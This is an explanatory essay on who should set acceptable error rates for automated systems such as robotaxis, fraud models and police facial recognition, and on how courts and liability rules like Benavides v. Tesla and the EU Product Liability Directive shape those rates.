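An empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January. The car had just dropped off a passenger there. The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but still hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The Waymo had been travelling at 17 miles per hour, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The limit there was 25, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

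After a Waymo car hit a girl, the company's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) described the crash as evidence of the car's "material safety benefit". The car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a much worse injury.

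Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo made the wrong comparison. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have seen the risk and slowed down before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but old drivers have much better safety records.

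Waymo's statement does not name its model, but Koopman likens the claim to the company's NIEON model, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that this modelled driver never loses concentration and takes over the robotaxi's speed and position at the moment danger appears. They tested it on 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo software prevented 12 of the collisions and the modelled driver 10. Because the modelled driver always starts at the robotaxi's speed, the test measures how well each responds to an emergency but cannot show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly.

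By a rough calculation, Waymo's car could have stopped before reaching the girl if it had approached at less than about 16 miles per hour. Equally hard braking over a fixed distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Waymo's car lost at least 17² − 6² = 253, so it could have stopped from any speed below √253, or about 16. At 15, the limit in the zone it had just left, it might not have touched her. The modelled human, who reacts later, would have had to approach at around 10 to stop in time. This assumes she would have stepped out at the same distance in front of the car, and the real timing would have been different. But the calculation supports Koopman's view that a small amount of caution can matter as much as very fast reactions.

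Waymo (2026) has since described a model that could address the criticism, a "reference driver" built with researchers at Delft University of Technology that can anticipate a risk and act before an emergency begins. Waymo does not apply the model to the Santa Monica crash in its announcement. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

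More broadly, Koopman thinks the public will accept "better than a human driver" only if it holds crash by crash. In a reply to a reader, he calls the comparison with humans valid but rejects using net statistics to make it. He expects society to demand that robotaxis be judged one incident at a time, whether or not that produces the best total outcome. He also disputes Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers around school buses. He says the available data suggest it is perhaps ten times worse, but he does not show in his post how he arrived at that figure.

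His test would be too strict as a condition for letting the cars drive at all. Any large fleet will eventually have a crash that a careful person would have avoided, even if it prevents a hundred others. Hindsight also makes people demanding. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants in British government workshops often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided whatever collision they were discussing. Defenders of the cars add that real human drivers are often less careful than Koopman's ideal. One points out in KQED's report that Waymo's cars keep to school-zone speed limits, which many people do not.

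Judging each crash makes good sense, however, as a way of deciding what a company must explain and fix. The girl's parents can learn from an average that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and that she was probably safer for living among them. They cannot learn from it that the car should have been doing 17 miles per hour past that queue, or whether a human driver would have hit her too. A safer fleet spares many people whom human drivers would have hurt, but it may also hurt a few whom they would have missed. The woman whom a Cruise robotaxi dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023 was probably one of those few, since a human driver would likely have stopped, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) observes.

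### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys consistently find that people want automated cars to be safer than human drivers, often by a wide margin. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Each rated how acceptable various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, would be for either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of people to accept the risk.

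Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths, about 5.5. But the participants were also unhappy with the risk from human driving. Half would accept a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 from human-driven cars and 1 in 450,000 from self-driving ones, when the real risk on Korean roads was about 1 in 12,000. People evidently put up with a much higher risk every day than they say they will accept. Their answers are therefore more reliable as evidence that they want a safety margin than as a measure of how large it has to be.

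*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people in the United States. The researchers asked some participants how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked others the same about a human taxi driver. In the first study, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median participant also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

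The third study tested whether this overconfidence explained the demand for safety. The researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. Those participants rated themselves safer than about 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the other group. They also accepted less safe human taxi drivers, but the safety they required of self-driving cars did not change significantly. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

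Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine even when it performs as well as a person. They worry that such biases could delay a technology that saves lives. Liu, Wang and Vincent point to a lack of trust. They told 292 students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because it frightened them more.

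Both studies asked people to imagine being passengers, who can choose another taxi. A British survey in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* asked a question closer to a bystander's position, whether people would support the widespread introduction of automated cars. The share in support almost doubled if the cars reduced deaths and serious injuries by 10%, compared with no change. The same organisation found that 37% of people would use a car as safe as a careful and competent driver, and about three in four would use one that was much safer.

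Pedestrians and cyclists may be less wary of automated cars than drivers are. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which they viewed the cars more favourably, and criticises most studies for not measuring how dangerous people find the human drivers around them. Familiarity may matter too. For *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had encountered robotaxis, including 435 who had never ridden in one. Overall, 61% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 13% nationally. The survey cannot show that experience caused the difference, because people in the Bay Area may have been keener on the technology to begin with.

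Some of the demand for extra safety is hard to defend. A passenger who overrates her own driving may turn down a car that drives more safely than she does. But bystanders have good reasons to want that extra safety. A fault can affect every car at once, and pedestrians take on a risk that they do not impose in return. The company also often supplies the evidence, and distrust can be sensible when people cannot check the average they are quoted.

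None of these reasons supports a fixed multiple such as four or five. A margin that allows for weak evidence should shrink as the evidence improves, and one that allows for shared faults should depend on how quickly the company finds and fixes them. Requiring a margin can also lead to more deaths. Suppose cars twice as safe as people could take over all the driving in a region where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year. Each year spent waiting for cars five times as safe would mean 500 more deaths. Many of the dead would be pedestrians and cyclists, who are among the bystanders the margin is meant to protect.

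## Who has standing to decide

Engineers can measure how often a system makes mistakes, but somebody also has to judge how bad the mistakes are to decide how much safer than human drivers a robotaxi must be, or how many innocent people a police camera may flag. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether the people who do the measuring can leave that judgement to others.

### Is an error rate a technical matter?

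In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The same test result might justify selling a batch of roller skate bearings but not a batch of polio vaccine. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

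Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the stakes should affect the decision but denied that the scientist should make it. Suppose a laboratory is 99% sure that a batch of vaccine contains no live virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, its verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought it should report the probability and let each decide.

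Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that the difficulty might be fatal to his own account, but said it could not rescue Rudner's.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000): scientists make value judgements long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got different results each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 evaluation, in which seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls all doubtful growths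 harmless may make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all cancer may cause needless regulation.

People who label training data face the same problem. Suppose an agency has 1,000 old benefit claims, of which 100 are clearly fraudulent and another 100 could be fraud or honest mistakes. If staff label the doubtful claims as fraud, a model trained on all 1,000 will estimate the average chance of fraud at about 20% instead of 10%. An official who sees only the model's estimates cannot tell that staff made this choice.

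Not everyone accepts the argument from inductive risk. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment and objects that the argument relies on a kind of statistical test that poorly describes risk assessors' work. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, says some arguments that learning algorithms must contain values are too hasty, though he agrees that values enter when people build them in practice. But whatever scientists ought to do, a system with a threshold either raises an alert or stays silent, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough for an alert.

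### When the product comes with a threshold

Jeffrey's division of labour could work for a classifier if the supplier delivered reliable probabilities and the buyer chose the threshold. It fails when the product comes with a default threshold. Suppose two benefits agencies buy the same fraud model, which by default flags claims with at least a 50% chance of fraud. That default is wrong for both agencies. The first responds to a flag only by checking the file, so it regards a missed fraud as four times as bad as a wrong flag, and its best threshold is 20%. The second suspends payments and regards a wrong flag as four times as bad as a missed fraud, so its best threshold is 80%.

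A buyer can change the default setting, but only if its staff know that the setting matters and have the figures to choose a better one. If they leave it alone, the supplier has chosen for them. The supplier could avoid this by shipping the product without a default and listing the error rates for each group of people at each setting.

Even that might not be enough, because developers can build the costs of errors into a model while training it. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, explains that different costs can produce different models from the same data. Some models also give only a yes or no, with no probability for a buyer to use. Karaca sides with Jeffrey on one point, arguing that checking how well a model's predictions match the known answers involves no social values, although choosing the test data does.

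Karaca describes developers weighting errors according to how much risk the model's intended users can bear. In his example, a bank weighs the cost of refusing a reliable borrower against the cost of lending to an unreliable one. The calculation includes only the bank's costs, not the refused borrower's loss. Jeffrey's proposal has a similar gap. His doctor presumably wants what is best for the child, but a police force choosing a threshold has different interests from the people walking past its camera.

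Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that designing tools to predict reoffending requires trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decisions do. He discusses a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, although the company that made the tool kept its method secret. Such a defendant cannot find out which trade-offs the company made. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, adds that victims of such a system have to prove it wrong despite evidence of its success.

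### Comparing the claimants

If setting an error rate takes more than technical skill, engineers have no automatic right to do it. The table compares them with five other claimants.

| Claimant | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Ability to revise the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Know the error rates, seldom the harm | Their employer wants sales | To their employer | Quick until the product ships |
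| Deployers | See daily results, but may never hear of wrong flags | Often bear little of the harm from wrong flags | Police to courts and elected officials, companies mainly to owners | Immediate, and possibly secret |
| Standards bodies | Strong on testing | Industry often supplies the experts | Little to the public | Slow |
| Regulators | Good if they can demand data | May also have to promote the industry | To ministers, legislatures and courts | Moderate |
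| Legislatures | Broad, with little time for detail | Want savings and the majority's votes | To voters | Slow, but can delegate |
| Affected public | Know the harm, seldom the rates | May undervalue benefits to others | To nobody in particular | None unless the law provides it |

Deployers have the best practical claim to decide, since they can spot a problem and change a setting the same day. But they can also change it in the wrong direction, as British police chiefs did in 2024 when they abandoned a higher threshold for database searches because forces were losing leads. Developers of the most capable AI models also decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, with almost no public consultation.

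Standards bodies look more neutral, but they can end up making decisions that legislators avoided. The EU's AI Act presumes that a company meets a requirement if it follows the official standard for that requirement. Companies can afford to send experts to the committees that write these standards, while benefit claimants and pedestrians rarely can.

A legislature has the strongest democratic claim to decide. It can ban a use or set limits that every deployer must obey. Facial recognition has spread across police forces and businesses in Britain without any specific legislation, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Even if Parliament legislated, it could not revise a threshold every time a supplier updates its software.

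It therefore makes sense to divide the job. A legislature could require a maximum false positive rate and name a regulator to set it, publish the reasons and lower it as software improves. Engineers would measure the rates at each setting, and deployers would choose a setting within the limit. Gikay (2026), responding to the British consultation on police facial recognition, calls for an independent body that both sets and enforces standards, with a single place for people to complain. Complaints would help the regulator notice when the rate was too high. The Home Office has said it would expect its new oversight body to set national quality standards, which could include a maximum false positive rate.

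The main danger is that the regulator comes to share the industry's priorities. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, must both promote commercial rocket launches and protect people under the flight path. A regulator whose only duty was to the public would be safer, provided it had enough staff to check what companies told it.

### Acceptable risk is not the same as trust

Officials can judge a risk acceptable without persuading the people exposed to it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2022) criticises the Act for in effect treating a system as trustworthy once someone has judged its risks acceptable. The paper starts from the European Commission's view that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and required high-risk systems to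 pass an assessment meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

People's trust in a system may not match how acceptable its risk is. A claimant may distrust an accurate fraud model because the agency hid the failures of an earlier one, while a passer-by may trust a very inaccurate camera because she has never met anyone it flagged by mistake. Laux and colleagues warn of this mismatch between how far people trust AI and how far it deserves their trust. They wrote about the proposed Act, but the final version still relies on a judgement of acceptable risk, which the provider makes first.

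*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more sympathetic account, in which the Act assigns proxies of trustworthiness based on risk. One proxy is the CE mark, which shows that a high-risk system conforms to the Act. Proxies help buyers who cannot test a product themselves. A bystander can learn from the mark that the system went through an assessment, but not whether anyone asked people like her how many mistakes they would tolerate.

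### A say for everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed it in 1970 as a possible answer to who belongs in a democracy. The principle suits bystanders because it bases their say on what might happen to them, not on whether they bought the system or live in the right district.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, partly because nobody knows in advance whom a system will harm. A man who looks like a wanted burglar has a lot at stake in a face recognition camera's match threshold, but he doesn't know it. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out a deeper problem, which is that whom a decision affects depends on its outcome. If a city might put cameras in any of ten districts, residents of all ten have an interest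 in the choice, including those who end up with no camera. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

People also have different amounts at stake. A shopper who gains slightly from less theft and a man whom police might hold overnight are both affected, but if everyone affected had an equal vote, a thousand such shoppers would outvote him. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. This is a better rule for setting error rates than equal votes, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and a crime victim could reasonably claim a large stake too.

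The principle is still useful for deciding whom to consult. A regulator can invite people whom a system has already harmed, people from groups with higher measured error rates, and people who would suffer if it missed a real case. In Amsterdam, developers explained their fraud model to people it might flag because a council of benefit claimants was involved, although the council had no veto.

### Asking the public

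The British Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of people in England and Wales. Researchers invited 9,676 members of a survey panel to take part in January 2025, and 3,920 gave usable answers. The researchers recruited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales, then weighted the results to match the population.

Police use of the technology was supported by 64% and opposed by 11%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points on the first figure. POST notes that other British research found similar results. Support rose with trust in the police, from 30% among people who did not trust them at all to 81% among those who trusted them completely. A year later, in a survey of 1,001 people reported by Policing Insight, almost 80% were comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists, but only about 55%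 trusted the police to use the technology.

These answers are good evidence that most people do not want a ban, but they show little about what error rate people would accept. The survey described four uses of facial recognition, and none included police stopping the wrong person. Although 49% of respondents were worried about false identification, none of the published questions covered how much of it they would accept. Only a quarter had heard more than a little about police use of the technology. They answered months before the Home Office publicly admitted that the national database software made more mistakes about some groups than others.

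A survey could ask about the trade-off directly, for instance whether people would accept 60 wrong alerts, or only five, to find one more wanted person. Their answers might depend on the crime and on what happens after an alert, so the survey would have to describe both. Involving more people in writing the questions would also help. The Home Office consulted the police chiefs' council, the College of Policing and an independent ethics group on its questionnaire, but lists no organisation representing people the police had wrongly stopped.

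A minister wrote of being "encouraged by the findings" of the survey in the Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, a letter published with the consultation. The government also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups, to reach people who might not answer a traditional consultation. In November 2026 the Home Office said it had considered both exercises when drawing up its plans. It said the public supported a specific law but disagreed about what should be in it. Neither exercise led ministers to propose a maximum error rate.

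In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 members of the public as a Citizens' Biometrics Council. The members heard from experts and discussed what they had learned before making recommendations. In its 2021 report, the council called for stronger legislation, an independent oversight body, and minimum standards for how organisations design and use biometric technology.

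A council of fifty people cannot statistically represent a country, but its members can learn what a false positive is before giving an opinion, which makes this method better suited to choosing an error rate. The council's influence is harder to establish. A legal review that the institute commissioned also called for new legislation in 2022, and the government promised a law and an oversight body four years later. The government had held its own consultation by then, so the council may have contributed a lot or very little. A government could give such a council more power by asking it to choose between several settings with measured error rates and promising to publish its reasons if it rejects the choice.

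### When the errors fall on a minority

A majority may support a system partly because its mistakes are unlikely to harm them. Suppose a city of a million people, 10% of whom belong to a minority, votes on whether to install a police camera. Each year the camera would lead police to wrongly stop 9 of the 900,000 people in the majority, or 1 in 100,000, and 100 of the 100,000 people in the minority, or 1 in 1,000. Everyone in the city would accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 in return for less crime. If people vote based on their own risk, the camera wins with 90% of the vote. Yet the average risk across the city is about 1 in 9,200, which is higher than anyone was willing to accept.

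British evidence partly resembles this case. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at certain settings, police software produced more incorrect matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. In a Home Office survey, white respondents were more likely to support police use of facial recognition, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Gender did not fit this pattern, since the software also made more mistakes about women, but men were more likely to oppose the technology.

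Supporters of the camera can reply that people in the minority are victims of crime too, and that giving every minority a veto would block many useful policies. Members of a minority also don't all think alike. Even among people who did not trust the police at all, only 39% opposed facial recognition. These are good reasons not to let one group's opposition settle whether police may use a camera, but they don't justify letting the majority decide how much risk that group must bear.

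A limit that applies separately to each group would protect the minority without giving it a veto. If the city adopted everybody's own limit of 1 in 10,000, the police would have to cut wrongful stops in the minority by nine-tenths before using the camera. They might do this by buying better software, shortening the watchlist or raising the threshold. Raising the threshold would mean missing some wanted people, so the majority would lose part of the benefit, but its members would live under a limit they had already accepted for themselves.

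### Equal error rates or equal precision

People who agree that a system should treat groups equally still have to choose what to equalise. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will be rearrested if a court releases them before trial. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, it flags 80% of those who would be rearrested and 10% of those who would not.

| Group | Would be rearrested | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | False positive rate | Precision |
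|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 90 | 10% | 47% |
| B | 300 | 240 | 70 | 10% | 77% |

The error rates are equal, but precision, the chance that a flag is right, is much higher in group B because rearrest is more common there. To match that precision in group A while still correctly flagging 80 people, the court would have to cut wrong flags in group A from 90 to about 23. Group A's false positive rate would then be 2.6%, compared with 10% in group B. As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ and the tool makes some wrong flags, the groups cannot have the same precision and the same rates of both kinds of error. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores.

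A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance that the tool will wrongly flag her, while a judge needs to know how often a flag is right. Going back to human judgement would not avoid the choice between these measures, because the trade-offs arise whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction, as Skeem and Lowenkamp point out in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*.

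*Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) describes a court choosing between three risk-assessment tools. The first is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. The second has equal error rates across groups but makes slightly more mistakes overall. The third is as accurate as the first and as even across groups as the second, but needs more sensitive personal data. American and European policy documents call for accuracy, fairness and privacy without ranking them, so critics can find fault with any of the three tools. Bambauer and Zarsky accuse lawmakers of abdicating their responsibility to choose. They argue that until the law sets priorities, a tool should count as "fair enough" if its developer weighed the trade-offs carefully.

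Their standard gives a conscientious developer a reasonable defence against critics who demand everything at once. It protects defendants much less, because a developer can weigh the options carefully and still choose the one its customers want. If a legislature decided which measure took priority, developers would have to design for it, and a defendant's lawyer could check whether they had.

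## Liability and compensation as a way of setting the rate

Where no legislature or regulator has set an error rate, courts can still influence it after someone has been hurt. Judges and juries decide what a deployer must pay for a particular mistake, though they hardly ever name a rate. The amount the deployer expects to pay for future mistakes affects which threshold is cheapest.

### Negligence, strict liability and the threshold

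In negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the size of the loss. The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

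B < P × L.

If the precaution makes the accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard whenever its software estimates that the chance of a person being ahead is above a threshold. The table gives invented yearly figures for a fleet, counting each injured pedestrian as $1 million of harm.

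| Threshold for braking | Cost of needless stops to the company | Harm to pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| 20% | $6 million | $3 million | $9 million |

With no liability, the company chooses 90%, because it pays only for needless stops. Under the Hand formula, moving to 50% costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so the company owes pedestrians that precaution. Moving to 20% would cost another $3 million and prevent only $2 million of harm, so the company does not owe them that further step. A company that stays at 90% is negligent and pays $11 million, while one that moves to 50% pays $3 million. Under strict liability, the company pays the total for whichever row it chooses, and 50% is again the cheapest.

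The two rules lead to the same threshold but treat victims differently. At 50%, the five pedestrians still hurt each year receive nothing under negligence and $5 million under strict liability. Strict liability also rewards the company for preventing injuries in ways a court might never consider, such as fitting a better sensor or driving fewer empty miles.

Both results depend on victims collecting compensation. If only one injured pedestrian in ten does, strict liability costs the company $2 million at 90% and $3.5 million at 50%. Under negligence, the figures are $2 million and $3 million. Under either rule, the company spends less by returning to 90%.

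### Elmore and the stranger on the road

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended strict liability for defective products to bystanders. A recently bought car had swerved across a road and hit another vehicle, killing someone in it, and the plaintiffs blamed a faulty drive shaft. The court held that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, and perhaps more, because buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, and bystanders can't.

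That reasoning applies even more strongly to software, which a pedestrian has no way to inspect. But *Elmore* settled only who may sue. A bystander still has to prove that the product was defective, and in some states the test for a defect depends on what buyers expect.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him. It led to the first Autopilot trial in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

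In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

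The jury did not publish its reasoning, but a pre-trial order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) explains why Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. The plaintiffs' experts identified three design defects:

- Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- It did too little to keep drivers attentive.
- It detected obstacles ahead but neither warned McGee in time nor braked.

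The judge asked whether a reasonable consumer in McGee's position would have expected a warning or automatic braking. Florida's "consumer expectations" test treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Benavides Leon had bought nothing from Tesla, yet her family's claim could depend on what Tesla's customers expected of their cars. If drivers came to expect very little of such systems, the test could protect bystanders less. Florida also has a "risk-utility" test, which depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable harm. This test is closer to the Hand formula and can include everyone's injuries.

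Judge Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly let people who are not customers sue over inadequate warnings. But she dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do, because the victims had never relied on Tesla's statements. This result is awkward for bystanders, because an exaggerated statement may make a driver careless, and the person he hits may never have heard it.

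Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages partly because federal investigators had recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and there was evidence that Tesla could have done so. A few months earlier, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, finding that the technology was "state-of-the-art". Bloom said she had more complete evidence. Even so, a manufacturer would learn little from both decisions about how many such crashes the law tolerates.

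In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, calls the award an "innovation tax" and argues that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that a car that braked for hazards outside its lane would also brake for hazards that weren't there, and might be hit from behind.

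The braking argument is right about a weakness of trials, which is that a jury sees the one case in which the car failed to brake and none of the needless stops that a lower braking threshold would have caused. But the argument does not apply to the complaint that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, since switching Autopilot off there would not have made the car brake for imaginary hazards.

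The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was bad enough to deserve punishment. Electrek reports that Tesla says a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's own share of compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

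### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The person need not have bought the product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's introductory text refers to the expectations of the public at large, which suits a pedestrian better than a test based on what drivers expect.

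The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

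The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A man arrested after a false match cannot use it to claim for his night in custody, and a family whose benefit stops cannot use it to claim the missing money. The directive also mostly targets manufacturers, and sound software may not count as defective just because a police force sets a very low match threshold.

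The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 that would have helped with such cases. According to Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe*, it would have covered harm to fundamental rights, given victims of high-risk systems access to evidence, and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the damage. It would have applied to professional users of AI as well as manufacturers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

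Legislators left open what error rate is acceptable, so courts applying the new directive will still have to judge it. Nobody is entitled to expect a car that never misses a pedestrian, so a single crash does not prove a defect. A judge may have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect one missed pedestrian per million crossings or one per ten million.

### Errors that never reach a court

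Many mistakes are too small to sue over. Suppose a fraud model wrongly freezes 10,000 accounts, costing each customer £300. If a lawsuit costs £5,000, no customer has a financial reason to sue alone, although their losses total £3 million. Group actions can help, but someone has to find the victims and prove that the same fault affected them.

Secrecy prevents other claims. People may never learn that software flagged them, and those who suspect it seldom have the records. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs needed a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it did not have. Tesla called this an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Someone who lost only a month's benefit could not pay for such an expert.

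Sometimes courts will not make the deployer compensate the victim. In a 1989 English case, *Jones v Department of Employment*, a man who had wrongly lost unemployment benefit won his appeal to a tribunal and then sued for negligence. The Court of Appeal ruled that the benefits official owed him no duty of care, because the benefits system had its own route of appeal. In the United States, legal immunity often protects police officers, and federal law shields platforms from most claims over what users post. People falsely accused by Michigan's MiDAS system sued in 2015, but the state's highest court did not settle that they could seek damages until 2022.

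The most general difficulty is with negligence law, which holds people liable for harm they could have avoided by taking more care. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, studies tools that advise a person, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor. These tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot, so their users often cannot tell a good recommendation from a mistake. The errors become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" and stop being anybody's fault. A tool could therefore reduce injuries while leaving the remaining victims unable to recover compensation.

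Courts usually learn over time what counts as reasonable care with a new technology. Selbst doubts this will happen quickly with AI, because companies keep their systems secret and change them fast, and because a tool's performance depends on where people use it. Selbst also argues that moving every claim to the manufacturer would not solve the problem, since a careless user could then escape responsibility by buying better software. Selbst calls for laws requiring systems to be transparent and interpretable, or for other ways of compensating victims, and points out that tort law does not regulate some common uses of AI at all, including policing and lending.

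Selbst's argument is strongest when applied to the person who receives a single alert or recommendation. Although an officer cannot predict which match will be wrong, the police force can predict how many will be, and it can test several thresholds before choosing one. Because the Hand formula uses probabilities, a court could in principle ask whether a reasonable force would have chosen that threshold. The obstacle is getting the case to court with the test results in evidence. Botero Arcila notes that American courts have tended to blame the human working with the system rather than the company that designed or deployed it.

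### What settlements show

Even a strong claim can take years to resolve. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in June 2024, more than four years after police arrested him on a false face match. Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after another false match, also settled for $300,000 in 2024. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police wrongly arrested her for carjacking in 2023. A federal judge dismissed her claim in 2025, finding that the detective had sufficient grounds for the arrest.

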